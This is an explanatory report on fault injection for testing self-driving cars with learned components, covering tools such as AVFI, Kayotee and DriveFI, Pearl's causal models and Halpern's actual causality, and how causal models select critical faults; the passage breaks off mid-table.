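# Causal and counterfactual fault injection for testing autonomous systems with learned components

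## What is fault injection, and what changes when part of the system is learned?

Fault injection means testing a computer system by breaking something in it on purpose and observing what happens. A tester might flip a bit in a processor, hold back a message between two programs or blot out part of a camera image. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, recommend fault injection as a way to show that a malfunction will not make the product unsafe (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023, *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*).

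Fault injection was first developed for hardware and software that people designed part by part. Self-driving cars, many robots and software agents built on language models also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network that detects pedestrians is the usual example. Some researchers choose which faults to inject into such systems by using causal models, which represent what influences what inside a system and how. They also ask counterfactual questions to establish what caused a failure, such as whether the same run would have stayed safe without the fault.

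Two older safety engineering tools serve a related purpose at the design stage. A fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system and works down, through AND and OR gates, to the basic events that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the individual parts and works up, using a table that lists how each part can fail, the effects of that failure, and how to detect it. Fault injection, by contrast, requires running the finished system or a simulation of it.

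### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that much later work relies on. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, which means somebody has to decide what counts as the cause.

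A fault can stay dormant for years until an input activates it. An error may never affect the system's external behavior, because a redundant part makes up for it or because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. Avizienis and colleagues also apply the definitions at every level, so the failure of one component acts as a fault in the larger system. For cars, it is less confusing to reserve "failure" for the whole vehicle and to call a wrong value inside it an error, whichever module produced it.

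Driving software is usually a pipeline. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes the layers in two industrial systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. A sensor layer cleans up the raw camera and laser-scanner data. Perception detects objects and lane markings and tracks them from frame to frame, while localization works out where the car is. Prediction projects where the other objects will go. Planning picks a path, and control turns it into throttle, brake and steering commands.

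Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the graphics processor while the perception network is processing an image of a stopped van. The flipped bit is the fault. It changes the network's output so that the van is missing from the list of obstacles, which is an error. The prediction module then projects no path for the van, the planner treats the lane as clear, and the controller holds the throttle when it should brake. Once the car is too close to stop in time, it is in a hazard, a state in which harm is likely, and if it hits the van, it has failed.

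Usually a fault does not lead to a failure. The software recomputes everything several times a second, so a good value soon replaces a bad one from one frame. The laser scanner may still detect the van, tracking retains an object that is missing from a single frame, and the controller smooths out sudden jumps in its commands. Or the road may be empty, so the error makes no difference. In all these cases, engineers say that the system has masked the fault.

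### How a campaign runs

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) describes an early fault injection tool for self-driving cars, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector. It can corrupt sensor data, flip or freeze bits in hardware, delay or drop messages, and add noise to a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training. The researchers used it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test a car driven by a neural network trained by imitation. They measured the share of trips the car completed, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between an injection and the first violation. In preliminary results, violations per kilometre rose sharply as they delayed the network's output for longer. At 15 frames a second, a 30-frame delay is a lag of two seconds.

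A year later, *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to Nvidia's own driving software. The team judged the driving systems in earlier injection studies, including AVFI's, too simple to represent a production car. But Nvidia's system is proprietary, and the team published its method without any measurements.

A Kayotee campaign begins with a scenario, such as one car following another on a highway, at set speeds and a set distance, when the leading car slows down. The tester then picks a fault model, which specifies where and when to inject the fault, how long it lasts and what value it takes. When one module passes a variable to the next, the tool can replace it with a random value, hold it at a fixed value such as the maximum speed command, scale it up or down, or delete it.

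Before injecting any faults, the tester records golden runs, which are runs of the same scenario with no fault. Several are needed because a simulated car and its simulated surroundings react to each other and never repeat a run exactly. Kayotee therefore synchronises its programs to limit the variation and uses the golden runs to find the normal range of each monitored variable. It then plans the injections and carries them out, with one or more faults per run, until the results reach the required statistical confidence.

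Each run then gets a label. If every monitored variable stays inside its golden range, the fault was masked. If the software crashes or hangs, the fault is at least detectable, and a backup can take over. Silent data corruption is harder to handle because the software carries on with a wrong value. The corruption may stop before the actuators or may change what the car does, and that change may or may not create a hazard. The "masked" label is relative, since more faults count as masked when fewer variables are monitored or the golden runs vary more.

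To decide whether a run became hazardous, Jha and colleagues compare the distance to the point of collision with the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = perception distance + reaction distance + braking distance

Perception distance is how far the car travels before it recognises a danger, and reaction distance is how far it then travels before the brake command goes out. At 55 miles an hour (about 24.6 metres a second), braking alone takes at least 64 metres. An alert human driver needs about 1.75 seconds to perceive a danger, in which the car travels 43 metres. Software that processes 7.5 frames a second takes at most one frame, in which the car travels 3.3 metres. That advantage shrinks quickly if an error persists. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments on Nvidia's software in which some objects stayed misclassified for up to eight frames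 in a row, long enough for the car to travel 26 metres at the same speed.

That 2019 study also reports numbers missing from the Kayotee paper. Jha and colleagues made 2,400 random injections into the graphics processor running Nvidia's software. In 7.35% of them the software crashed or hung, and in 1.9% a wrong command silently reached the actuators. None of the injections produced a hazard. This could mean that the car tolerates faults well or that random testing is poor at finding the dangerous ones, and the experiment alone does not show which.

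### Three places to inject

Hardware state is the lowest level. Kayotee flips one or two bits in the result of an instruction as it executes. This is close to what radiation does to a chip, except that the flip goes directly into a value the program is using, so the circuits have no chance to mask it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, instead flip bits in a network's stored weights. They flip two at a time because standard error-correcting memory repairs single flips but not double ones. A momentary disturbance then becomes a lasting error because the network uses the damaged weight on every later frame.

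Injection can also target the values that modules pass to each other, one level up. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) alter the information about surrounding vehicles on its way from perception to control. They delete a real vehicle, add a phantom one, blank out a sector of the view, shift positions or delay the data. (They call these distortions hallucinations; in the vocabulary above they are errors.) Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way came through. Over 18,356 runs, 8,695 of them without injection, every distortion raised the odds of a collision except an error in the perceived distance of the other vehicles, which reduced the safety margin without a significant rise in collisions. The vehicle positions came from the simulator's own record rather than a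 perception network, so the experiment measures how the controller performs when a car is missed, but not how often a real detector would miss one.

Testers can also corrupt the sensor input and leave the software unchanged. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a real embedded computer to drive a car on a simulated road. It delays camera frames until the software discards them, and it misaligns the camera's calibration. The set-up also allows bit flips in the processor, which damaged the car's success rate least when they hit perception, more when they hit planning, and most when they hit control. That ordering fits the account of masking, because an error in perception has to get past every later module, while an error in control reaches the wheels directly.

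Low-level faults are realistic, but most of them disappear before they affect the car's behaviour. Errors injected between modules affect it far more often, but testers must assume that something could really produce those errors.

### What a learned component changes

An engineer can look up what a module of conventional code should output. The definition of failure in Avizienis and colleagues depends on this, because correct service means carrying out a function that a specification describes. Nobody can write down the right output of a pedestrian detector for every possible image. Developers use labelled training examples instead, but these cover only a small fraction of the images a camera will capture.

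In simulation, the tester has two substitutes: the simulator's record of what is really on the road, and the golden run. The golden run is weaker because it reveals departures from usual behaviour, which may itself be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, without injecting any faults, 1% of the runs still ended in a lane-departure hazard.

A learned component can also be wrong when nothing is broken. Jha and colleagues discuss a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car ahead changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated, and its software recognised the next vehicle too late. Investigators attributed this to the design of the perception system and not to a malfunction. Such problems are not rare. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues cite their earlier analysis of road tests in California, which traced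 64% of disengagements (occasions when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over) to machine learning and 36% to the computer system. Kayotee mainly addresses problems in the computer system. Its developers also asked whether hardware errors harm safety more than the ordinary inaccuracy of the learned components, but they published no numbers on this, so the question stayed open.

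The older vocabulary barely covers such cases. A blind spot left by training resembles what Avizienis and colleagues call a development fault, because it enters before the system goes into use and lies dormant until a particular input activates it. In practice, a tester can reproduce or remove a programming mistake at a particular line of code, but a blind spot is spread over millions of weights. Testers therefore tend to inject the error that a blind spot would cause, such as an undetected pedestrian, rather than the blind spot itself. This makes injection between modules more important for learned systems than it was for conventional ones.

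How much an error matters depends heavily on the scene. In the reference tests that Yuan and Kurdahi report, the car completed nearly all its runs when it lost 1% of its camera frames, whatever the manoeuvre. At 10% the manoeuvres came apart:

| Manoeuvre | Runs completed, 1% of frames lost | Runs completed, 10% of frames lost |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp curve | 100% | 88.8% |
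| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |

A tester who had tried only vehicle following would have called the system robust.

Later modules may also hide a learned component's errors from anyone who watches only how the car drives. Nvidia's software includes a separate network that finds drivable space, and Jha and colleagues credit it with keeping the car safe when they corrupted the classification of obstacles. A safe run is therefore weak evidence that the perception network was right. This protection varies with the design. Zhao and colleagues point out that the last layers of openpilot's network compute distances and speeds by simple weighted sums, which pass distortions on.

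### Why testers cannot try every fault

The number of possible tests is the number of locations multiplied by the number of values and the number of moments. Jha and colleagues calculated this for a deliberately short list of 41 combinations of a module output and a corrupted value, mostly extremes such as full brake or no brake. Applying each combination at 2,400 moments in one driving scenario gives 98,400 single faults. At nine minutes of simulation each, testing them all would take 615 days. Testing every pair would take more than 80,000 years.

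The number of possible faults is even larger for bit flips. Zhao and colleagues put the number of places where a double bit flip could occur in a modern production driver-assistance system at over 53 billion. Each of their 60-second simulations has 6,000 time steps, so a single scenario allows more than 300 trillion combinations of location and time step.

Testers have traditionally sampled faults at random, which works when dangerous faults are reasonably common, but here they are uncommon. When Zhao and colleagues flipped two random bits at a random moment, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and left its lane in 1%, about the same as in the fault-free runs. When they used a search to choose two bits for their effect on the predicted path, still flipping them at a random moment, the figures rose to 31% and 68%. The figures rose to 42% and 76% when they also chose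 the moment, flipping the bits when the car was already close to another vehicle or to the edge of its lane. A campaign therefore needs some basis for choosing faults, and DriveFI, the tool behind the 615-day estimate, uses a causal model of the car.

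## What does it mean to say that a fault caused a failure?

A causal claim about faults can be general, such as "sensor dropouts make crashes more likely", or about a single event, such as "this dropout caused Tuesday's crash". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls these "type causality" and "actual causality". Safety testers need general claims to decide what to inject or fix, and single-event claims to investigate a crash.

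### Injecting a fault is an intervention

The usual mathematical form for both is the structural causal model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it in the 1990s from equations that go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds it from a set of variables to explain, a function that computes each of them from its direct causes, a set of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, and a probability for each combination of background values. A small model of a car with an unreliable sensor has three functions:

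rain = f₁(u₁)
dropout = f₂(rain, u₂)
crash = f₃(rain, dropout, u₃)

The u's stand for everything left out, such as a worn connector or the choices of other drivers. Once the u's have values, the functions determine the other variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from rain to dropout and from both rain and dropout to crash. Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that the equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The model computes the crash from the dropout, not the reverse.

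A learned component is one more function in such a model. A neural network with fixed weights turns an input into an output, and the tester needs to be able to run it but doesn't need to explain it. Feedback is harder to model because steering changes the next camera image, and the standard definitions assume a graph without loops. Halpern and Pearl solve this by giving each variable a time stamp, so that the image in frame 1 affects the steering in frame 1, which affects the image in frame 2.

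Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). A fault injection tool does this to running software. When Kayotee holds the speed command at its maximum, the planner still computes a command, but the controller receives the tool's value instead, and everything after that point runs its original code.

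The match is weaker if the injection tool changes anything besides the variable named in the fault model, for example by slowing down the processor. And if real dropouts come from a dip in the power supply that also disturbs the radar, an injected dropout leaves out the effect on the radar.

### Why logs and injections disagree

Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* uses a garden sprinkler to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither from the fact that it is running. Similarly, a dropout recorded in a log can be evidence about the conditions that led to it, while a dropout that a tester injects is not.

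Take an invented fleet on which it rains for 10% of trips. The sensor drops out on 20% of rainy trips and 1% of dry ones. After a dropout, the car crashes 30% of the time in rain and 5% of the time in the dry. Over 100,000 trips the numbers are as follows:

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Dropouts that occur by themselves | 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Crashes after those dropouts | 600 | 45 | 645 |
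| Crashes if a tester forces a dropout on every trip | 3,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 |

The logs show 645 crashes in 2,900 dropouts, or about 22%. Forcing a dropout on every trip gives 7.5%. Both figures are weighted averages of the same two crash rates:

P(crash | dropout) = 0.69 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22
P(crash | do(dropout)) = 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075

The calculations for logged and forced dropouts differ only in how they weight rainy and dry trips. Rainy trips account for 69% of logged dropouts because rain causes dropouts, but for only 10% of forced dropouts, which is the same as their share of all trips. A variable like rain that influences both the supposed cause and the effect is called a confounder.

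Both figures are correct. A remote operator who receives a dropout alert should expect a crash 22% of the time, because the alert is also evidence of rain. The 7.5% is the crash rate when a dropout is injected into a trip picked at random. Testers who choose the weather and the fault independently will get 7.5%, although the fleet's real dropouts end in a crash about three times as often. It is safer to report the 30% and the 5% separately, then weight them by the share of real dropouts that occur in each kind of weather.

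Engineers can compute the 7.5% from logs only because these logs record the weather. Without that record, two models could fit the logs equally well but give different effects for a dropout. Pearl calls an effect identifiable when the modeller's assumptions rule out such a difference. Engineers can use his do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), to determine whether passive data are enough for any given graph. Testers who can inject the dropout do not need the calculus to find this effect, because their choice of which trips get a dropout does not depend on the rain.

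### One run, replayed with one change

An average over many trips is not enough to determine whether a fault caused the failure on one of them. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a player who wins a dollar for calling a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. On average, calling heads does no better than calling tails. But a player who called heads and won knows that the coin landed heads, and can therefore be certain that calling tails would have lost.

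Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions makes use of that kind of knowledge. It has three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the circumstances of a particular run, the u's, from everything that happened in it, including how it ended. In a simulator, most of them are already saved: the random seed, the starting positions, the rules the other drivers follow, and the noise added to each sensor reading. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the inferred noise as a "random seed" for the altered model, and this is almost literally true for a simulator. After a crash on a real road, investigators have to estimate the circumstances from recordings. Several sets of circumstances may fit, in which case the answer is a probability.

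In the action step, the tester investigates a crash that followed a dropout by setting the dropout to "off" and leaving everything else alone, including the rain. In the prediction step, the tester runs the model forward again in the same circumstances. The car may now brake, and the vehicle behind may brake in response, but the weather and everything else that did not depend on the dropout stay the same. Reusing the random seed does not quite guarantee this, because if the braking car makes the simulator draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts and a different pedestrian may step into the road.

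Skipping abduction and simulating a similar trip without the fault discards evidence about the recorded trip. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains this problem for driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of what would follow a given driving action. The direct method gives the network the video up to the moment of decision and a different action, and the network generates a plausible future. This ignores the rest of the recording, which shows what happened next. If a van ahead braked hard one second after the decision, the van should also brake hard in the counterfactual video.

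One way to evaluate a counterfactual is to hold the circumstances fixed and override one mechanism. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with leaving all the mechanisms intact and letting the circumstances differ. On the backtracking reading, if the sensor had not dropped out, the day would probably have been dry. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't help us find out whether the dropout did any harm in the rain.

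### What counts as an actual cause

Under the obvious counterfactual test, which lawyers call "but for", a fault caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. The test fails when another fault would have produced the same crash anyway. Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and later revised it after a counterexample. Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is simpler than either.

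In that definition M is the causal model, u the circumstances of the run and φ the outcome, such as "the car crashed". The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that run. X = x, which may be one fault or several together, is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, whose values in this run are w, and another value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
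- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The fault and the crash must both have happened (AC1). It must be possible to prevent the crash by undoing the fault, if necessary while freezing a set W of other variables at the values they actually had (AC2). The cause must contain nothing superfluous (AC3). Without AC3, Halpern remarks, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. In a simulator, freezing a variable means replaying its recorded values while the other software runs live.

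Suppose a car's camera and lidar (a laser scanner) both miss a stopped van, and the car hits it. If either sensor had detected the van, the car would not have crashed. Each miss therefore passes the but-for test and is an actual cause by itself, and showing this doesn't require freezing any other variables at their actual values.

Now suppose instead that the perception software misses the van and the brakes are broken as well. Either fault is enough:

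crash = missed OR broken

If an investigator repairs only the perception software, the car still crashes because the brakes do not work. If the investigator repairs only the brakes, it still crashes because the software never uses them. By the but-for test, then, neither fault caused the crash. Freezing the other fault at its actual value does not help, since that keeps the fault in place. Repairing both does prevent the crash, so under the modified definition the pair is the cause, and each fault is "part of" a cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, each fault was a cause by itself, because they let the tester suppose the other was absent. Halpern sees some merit in both verdicts, but only the modified definition distinguishes a crash that required both faults from one that either fault alone would have caused.

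Many investigators would say that the missed van was the real cause, since nothing ever called on the brakes. Halpern discusses the same puzzle with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The definition gives the expected answer if the model contains a variable for what sets the two apart. For the car, this could be a brake command that the broken brakes ignore:

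ignored = (not missed) AND broken
crash = missed OR ignored

No brake command went out in the actual run, so "ignored" is false. If a tester holds it at false and undoes the miss, the crash no longer happens, so the missed van is an actual cause on its own. No similar test makes the brakes a cause, because the missed van leads to the crash whatever state the brakes are in.

Whether a fault counts as a cause therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the events better, which is what people usually disagree about. But the choice of model matters to a brake supplier who shares the blame under only one of the two models, although both predict exactly the same crashes.

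Halpern says he knows of no way to prove a definition of causation right, only ways to show that it is useful. His definition still has trouble with one of his own examples, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, and the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The definition would give the same undeserved credit to a safety monitor that disturbs a system and then rescues it. Halpern addresses this by adding a judgement about which hypothetical situations are normal, which the equations alone do not provide.

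Checking AC2 can also take a lot of computation. With 20 variables available to freeze, there are more than a million possible sets, and each may need its own simulation. Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply these definitions to safety problems. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies them to fault trees, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a simulated car driven by a neural network.

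### Adding a fault and removing one

Fault injection normally adds a fault to a run that went well. An accident investigator does the reverse and asks what would have happened if a fault had been absent from a run that failed. A fault that turns a safe situation into an unsafe one when a tester adds it is a critical fault. The two van examples respond to these tests in opposite ways:

| | Add one fault to a fault-free run | Remove one fault from a run with both |
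|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar must both miss the van | No crash | No crash |
| A missed van or broken brakes is enough | Crash | Crash |

Adding a fault shows whether it is sufficient to cause the failure in those circumstances, and removing it shows whether it was necessary. So testers who inject faults one at a time will never find the camera and lidar pair, and investigators who remove faults one at a time will wrongly clear both the perception software and the brakes.

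Within a single pair of runs the two tests amount to the same thing. If a safe run becomes a crash when the tester adds a fault, taking the fault out again restores the safe run. They come apart over many runs, because they start from different circumstances. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity (PN) accordingly:

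PS = P(crash if the fault is added | no fault, no crash)
PN = P(no crash if the fault is removed | fault, crash)

PN and PS can differ widely, as they do in the rainy fleet. Suppose that without a dropout the car crashes on 15% of rainy trips and 0.5% of dry ones, that rain is the only thing that influences both dropouts and crashes, and that a dropout never prevents a crash. Then 300 of the 600 crashes that followed a dropout in rain would have happened anyway, as would four or five of the 45 in dry weather. The dropout was therefore necessary in about 340 of the 645 crashes, so PN is 53%. Adding a dropout to a trip that had neither a dropout nor a crash would cause a crash only 5.5% of the time, because most of those trips are dry, so PS is 5.5%.

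A simpler calculation from the logs greatly overestimates the probability that the dropout was necessary for the crash. The crash rate is 22% with a dropout, about 13 times the 1.7% rate without one. Epidemiologists often convert such a ratio into the share of cases due to the cause by subtracting its inverse from one, which here gives 92%. The true probability is 53%. Tian and Pearl show that the conversion is valid only if there is no confounding and the cause never prevents the effect. They mention that courts have often treated a ratio above two as enough to establish responsibility. This fleet's ratio is far above two, but the dropout is only slightly more likely than not to have been necessary.

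Faults in a self-driving car probably prevent some crashes, since a car that pulls over when it loses a sensor may avoid a collision it would otherwise have had. Without the assumption that a fault never prevents a crash, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only a range for PN, in this example from 53% to 100%, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it. If the crashes happened in simulation, the tester can narrow the range by replaying each of the 645 crashes in the same circumstances without the dropout and counting how many end safely. The count's reliability depends on how exactly the simulator can repeat a run, and Kayotee's developers found that theirs never repeated one perfectly.

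Sufficiency also helps to explain why people single out one necessary cause over another. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people rarely blame the oxygen. In Pearl's calculation, the probability that striking a match would be sufficient to start a fire is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to one. The probability that adding oxygen would be sufficient is roughly the probability that somebody is striking a match, which is very low. If a lidar misses dark vehicles on one trip in five, and the camera independently misses them on one in a thousand, the camera's miss is like the match, and investigators will tend to name it as the cause. Halving either rate would still halve the crashes, so this is not a reason to repair the camera first.

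The calculation changes if the misses share a cause. Pearl imagines a single coin toss that decides both whether oxygen is present and whether someone strikes a match. Forcing a match to be struck then starts a fire half the time. But in any room without a fire, the oxygen must be missing, so striking a match there would do nothing. Fog that blinds both the camera and the lidar has the same effect on a test campaign. Every foggy trip past a stopped van ends in a crash, so the runs without a crash all took place in clear air, where the lidar works. A tester who replays only those runs with the camera blinded will see no crashes, and may conclude that the lidar always detects the van when the camera fails.

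## How can a causal model choose which fault to inject, and when?

DriveFI, which Jha and colleagues presented in June 2019, uses a causal model of the car to search for critical faults without simulating every fault at every moment. For each fault on a list and each moment of a recorded drive, the model estimates whether the car would still be safe a fraction of a second later. The testers then simulate only the faults predicted to make the car unsafe.

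The team worked with Nvidia's DriveAV and version 3.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, so the results describe driving systems of that time. Zhao and colleagues still cited the results in 2026 as evidence that random injection rarely reaches the dangerous faults, a claim worth checking against the results themselves.

### Safety potential

Jha and colleagues measure how safe the car is at each moment by a single quantity, the safety potential:

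δ = d_safe − d_stop

The stopping distance, d_stop, is how far the car travels before stopping if it brakes at the maximum comfortable rate. It excludes the perception and reaction distances that Kayotee adds. The safe distance, d_safe, is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The team calculates both distances along the road and sideways, and the car is safe if δ is positive in both directions. The edges of the lane count as objects, so drifting out of the lane also reduces δ.

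A fault f is critical at a given moment if the potential is positive without it and zero or less with it:

F_crit = { f : δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0 }

The value δ comes from the golden run, and δ̂ is the causal model's estimate for the same moment with the fault present. A fault can be critical in one camera frame and harmless in the next, so the resulting list specifies both what to inject and when.

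The measure can miss critical faults if the tester ignores the motion of other vehicles when calculating the safe distance. Jha and colleagues mention that production systems predict the paths of other vehicles for this purpose, but their own calculation uses the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. A car travelling at 33.5 metres a second (75 miles an hour), two seconds behind another, has a gap of 67 metres. At the braking rate implied by Kayotee's figures, about 4.7 metres per second squared, it needs 119 metres to stop, so its potential is −52 metres. Yet neither car is in much danger, because the one in front cannot stop instantly either. A critical fault has to start from a positive potential, so a tester who applied the measure this way would find no critical faults in much ordinary motorway traffic.

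### Predicting the next moment

The causal model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. Jha and colleagues took the causal links from the design of the driving software instead of learning them from data. The tracked objects, the lanes and the car's measured motion influence the planner's raw commands. Those commands influence the smoothed throttle, brake and steering commands, which influence the car's speed and heading a moment later.

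Tracking and smoothing carry information from one moment to the next, so the network contains three copies of the variables, for the moments k − 1, k and k + 1, with arrows running forward in time between them. One step lasts 1/7.5 of a second, the sampling interval of the slowest sensor.

Every variable x in the network follows the same simple rule:

Pr(x | π(x)) = N(μₓᵀ π(x), σₓ)

Here π(x) stands for the values of x's direct causes, μₓ for a list of weights and σₓ for the spread of a normal distribution. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, so the model represents the planner, the controller and the engine as weighted sums, however complicated they are. Jha and colleagues chose this form because it stays numerically stable when probabilities are very small, as they are for faults, and because it makes training easier. They also assume that the weights never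 change, so the same weights apply on an empty street and in front of a pedestrian.

To estimate the weights, the team recorded ordinary drives and drives with random faults. The faults were needed because some variables hardly change in normal driving, although the throttle, brake and steering commands take all their possible values. The team injected each type of fault at 20 to 50 randomly chosen frames and fitted the weights with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating unrecorded values and refitting the weights to them.

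With the weights in place, DriveFI needs one golden run of a scenario. It steps through the recording frame by frame and tries each fault in the network. Setting one variable to its corrupted value is the do(f) of the definition. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their golden values, written O below. The network then gives the most likely speed at the next step:

v̂ₖ₊₁ = the v that maximises Pr(vₖ₊₁ = v | do(f), Oₖ)

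It estimates the heading θ and the steering angle φ in the same way. The car's position follows from standard equations of motion, in which L is the distance between the axles:

dx/dt = v cos θ
dy/dt = v sin θ
dθ/dt = v tan φ / L

From that state, DriveFI calculates the car's stopping distance in an emergency stop, with maximum braking and the steering held still, by adding up the motion in small time steps until the car stops. On a straight road, the distance is v²/2a, where v is the car's speed at the start of the stop and a is the braking rate. The equations leave out skidding, slopes and the weather. If the stopping distance equals or exceeds the safe distance, the fault goes on the critical list for that frame. Finally, the team injects each fault on the list in a separate simulator run to see its actual effect.

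Jha and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. Using the golden values partly accomplishes abduction, the step that infers the circumstances of the particular run, such as where the pedestrian was. But the procedure is not a full counterfactual. Suppose the weighted sum gives 33.3 metres a second for the next speed in the golden run, but the recorded speed is 33.5. Something outside the model, perhaps a slight downhill slope, explains the difference. The slope would still be there with the fault, so a full counterfactual would add 0.2 to the predicted speed. DriveFI's formula takes the most likely speed and omits this correction. Usually this makes no difference, but 0.2 metres a second can matter when the car has little room to spare.

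### A throttle fault after a lane change

In the team's example of the method, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres a second when a human driver changes lanes in front of it, and its safety potential falls from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, the potential drops below zero, and even maximum braking cannot prevent a crash.

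Some invented numbers show how the model would arrive at this choice. Take the braking rate of 4.7 metres per second squared from above, and suppose the fitted weights imply that full throttle adds 0.75 metres a second in one step of the model. Raising the throttle by 0.4 then adds 0.3:

v̂ = 33.5 + 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 33.8 metres a second

The stopping distance grows from 118.6 to 120.8 metres. Whether that matters depends on the moment:

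| | Before the lane change | After the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety potential in the golden run | 20 m | 2 m |
| Extra stopping distance from the fault | 2.1 m | 2.1 m |
| Predicted potential with the fault | 17.9 m | −0.1 m |
| Critical fault? | No | Yes |

A small change in the inputs could also reverse this result. If full throttle added 10% less speed, the predicted potential would be just above zero and DriveFI would not select the fault. The fault's duration matters too. The car in Jha and colleagues' example makes 30 decisions a second. In one step of 1/30 of a second, the car in this calculation would gain only 0.075 metres a second and lose about half a metre of its margin, so the wrong command would have to persist for about four steps to use up the 2 metres.

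### What DriveFI found

For comparison, the team first injected faults at random. Neither the 2,400 graphics-processor bit flips described earlier nor random single errors in the software modules' outputs caused a hazard. Jha and colleagues also report that 0.02% of the bit flips led to misclassified objects, but 0.02% of 2,400 is less than one, so the percentage probably refers to something else, such as frames.

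Longer disturbances sometimes left the car unable to recover. In one run on DriveAV, a fault corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, and the car then braked until it had undone the extra speed. In another run, a throttle fault of the same length began at frame 400, too late for the car to recover.

DriveFI then searched three urban scenarios driven by Apollo, each 2,400 frames long. It chose from the earlier list of 41 combinations of a module output and a corrupted value, which Jha and colleagues call faults but this report calls errors. In under four hours it picked 561 errors as critical, and 460 of those (82%) produced a hazard in the simulator. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. Of the hazards, 95% were collisions with a pedestrian and the rest were lane violations. In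 a typical run with one of the selected errors, the car came within 0.32 metres of the nearest obstacle, compared with 11.19 metres in the golden runs.

Only 68 of the 7,200 frames were critical. In one scenario the other vehicles stayed in another lane, and DriveFI found no critical frames. The second scenario had about 21, around the moments when the pedestrian first appeared in the car's record of its surroundings and when the car began to brake. DriveFI chose to delete the pedestrian at the first moment and to make the car accelerate at the second. The third scenario had about 47, some of them on bends. Apollo follows the vehicle ahead when it loses the lane markings, so a missing lane was critical only where the road turned and there was no vehicle to follow.

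Of the faults DriveFI picked, 24% were errors in the throttle command, 18% were errors in the input to the controller, and 15% were wrong object classes after the software had merged its sensor data. DriveFI never picked 56% of the fault types. For example, it never picked a wrong object class from the camera alone, presumably because the lidar can still correct that error.

### How large was the speed-up?

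Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold acceleration, which they calculate by dividing 615 days of exhaustive testing by the four hours spent selecting faults. This understates the speedup in one respect, because the 615 days cover one scenario and the four hours cover three. But the four hours exclude the roughly 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults, which was necessary to find that 82% of them were dangerous. They also exclude the training runs, which took between 123 and 308 hours if each of the 41 types needed 20 to 50 runs of nine minutes.

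| Work counted for DriveFI | Hours | Exhaustive testing of all three scenarios would take |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 | 11,070 times as long |
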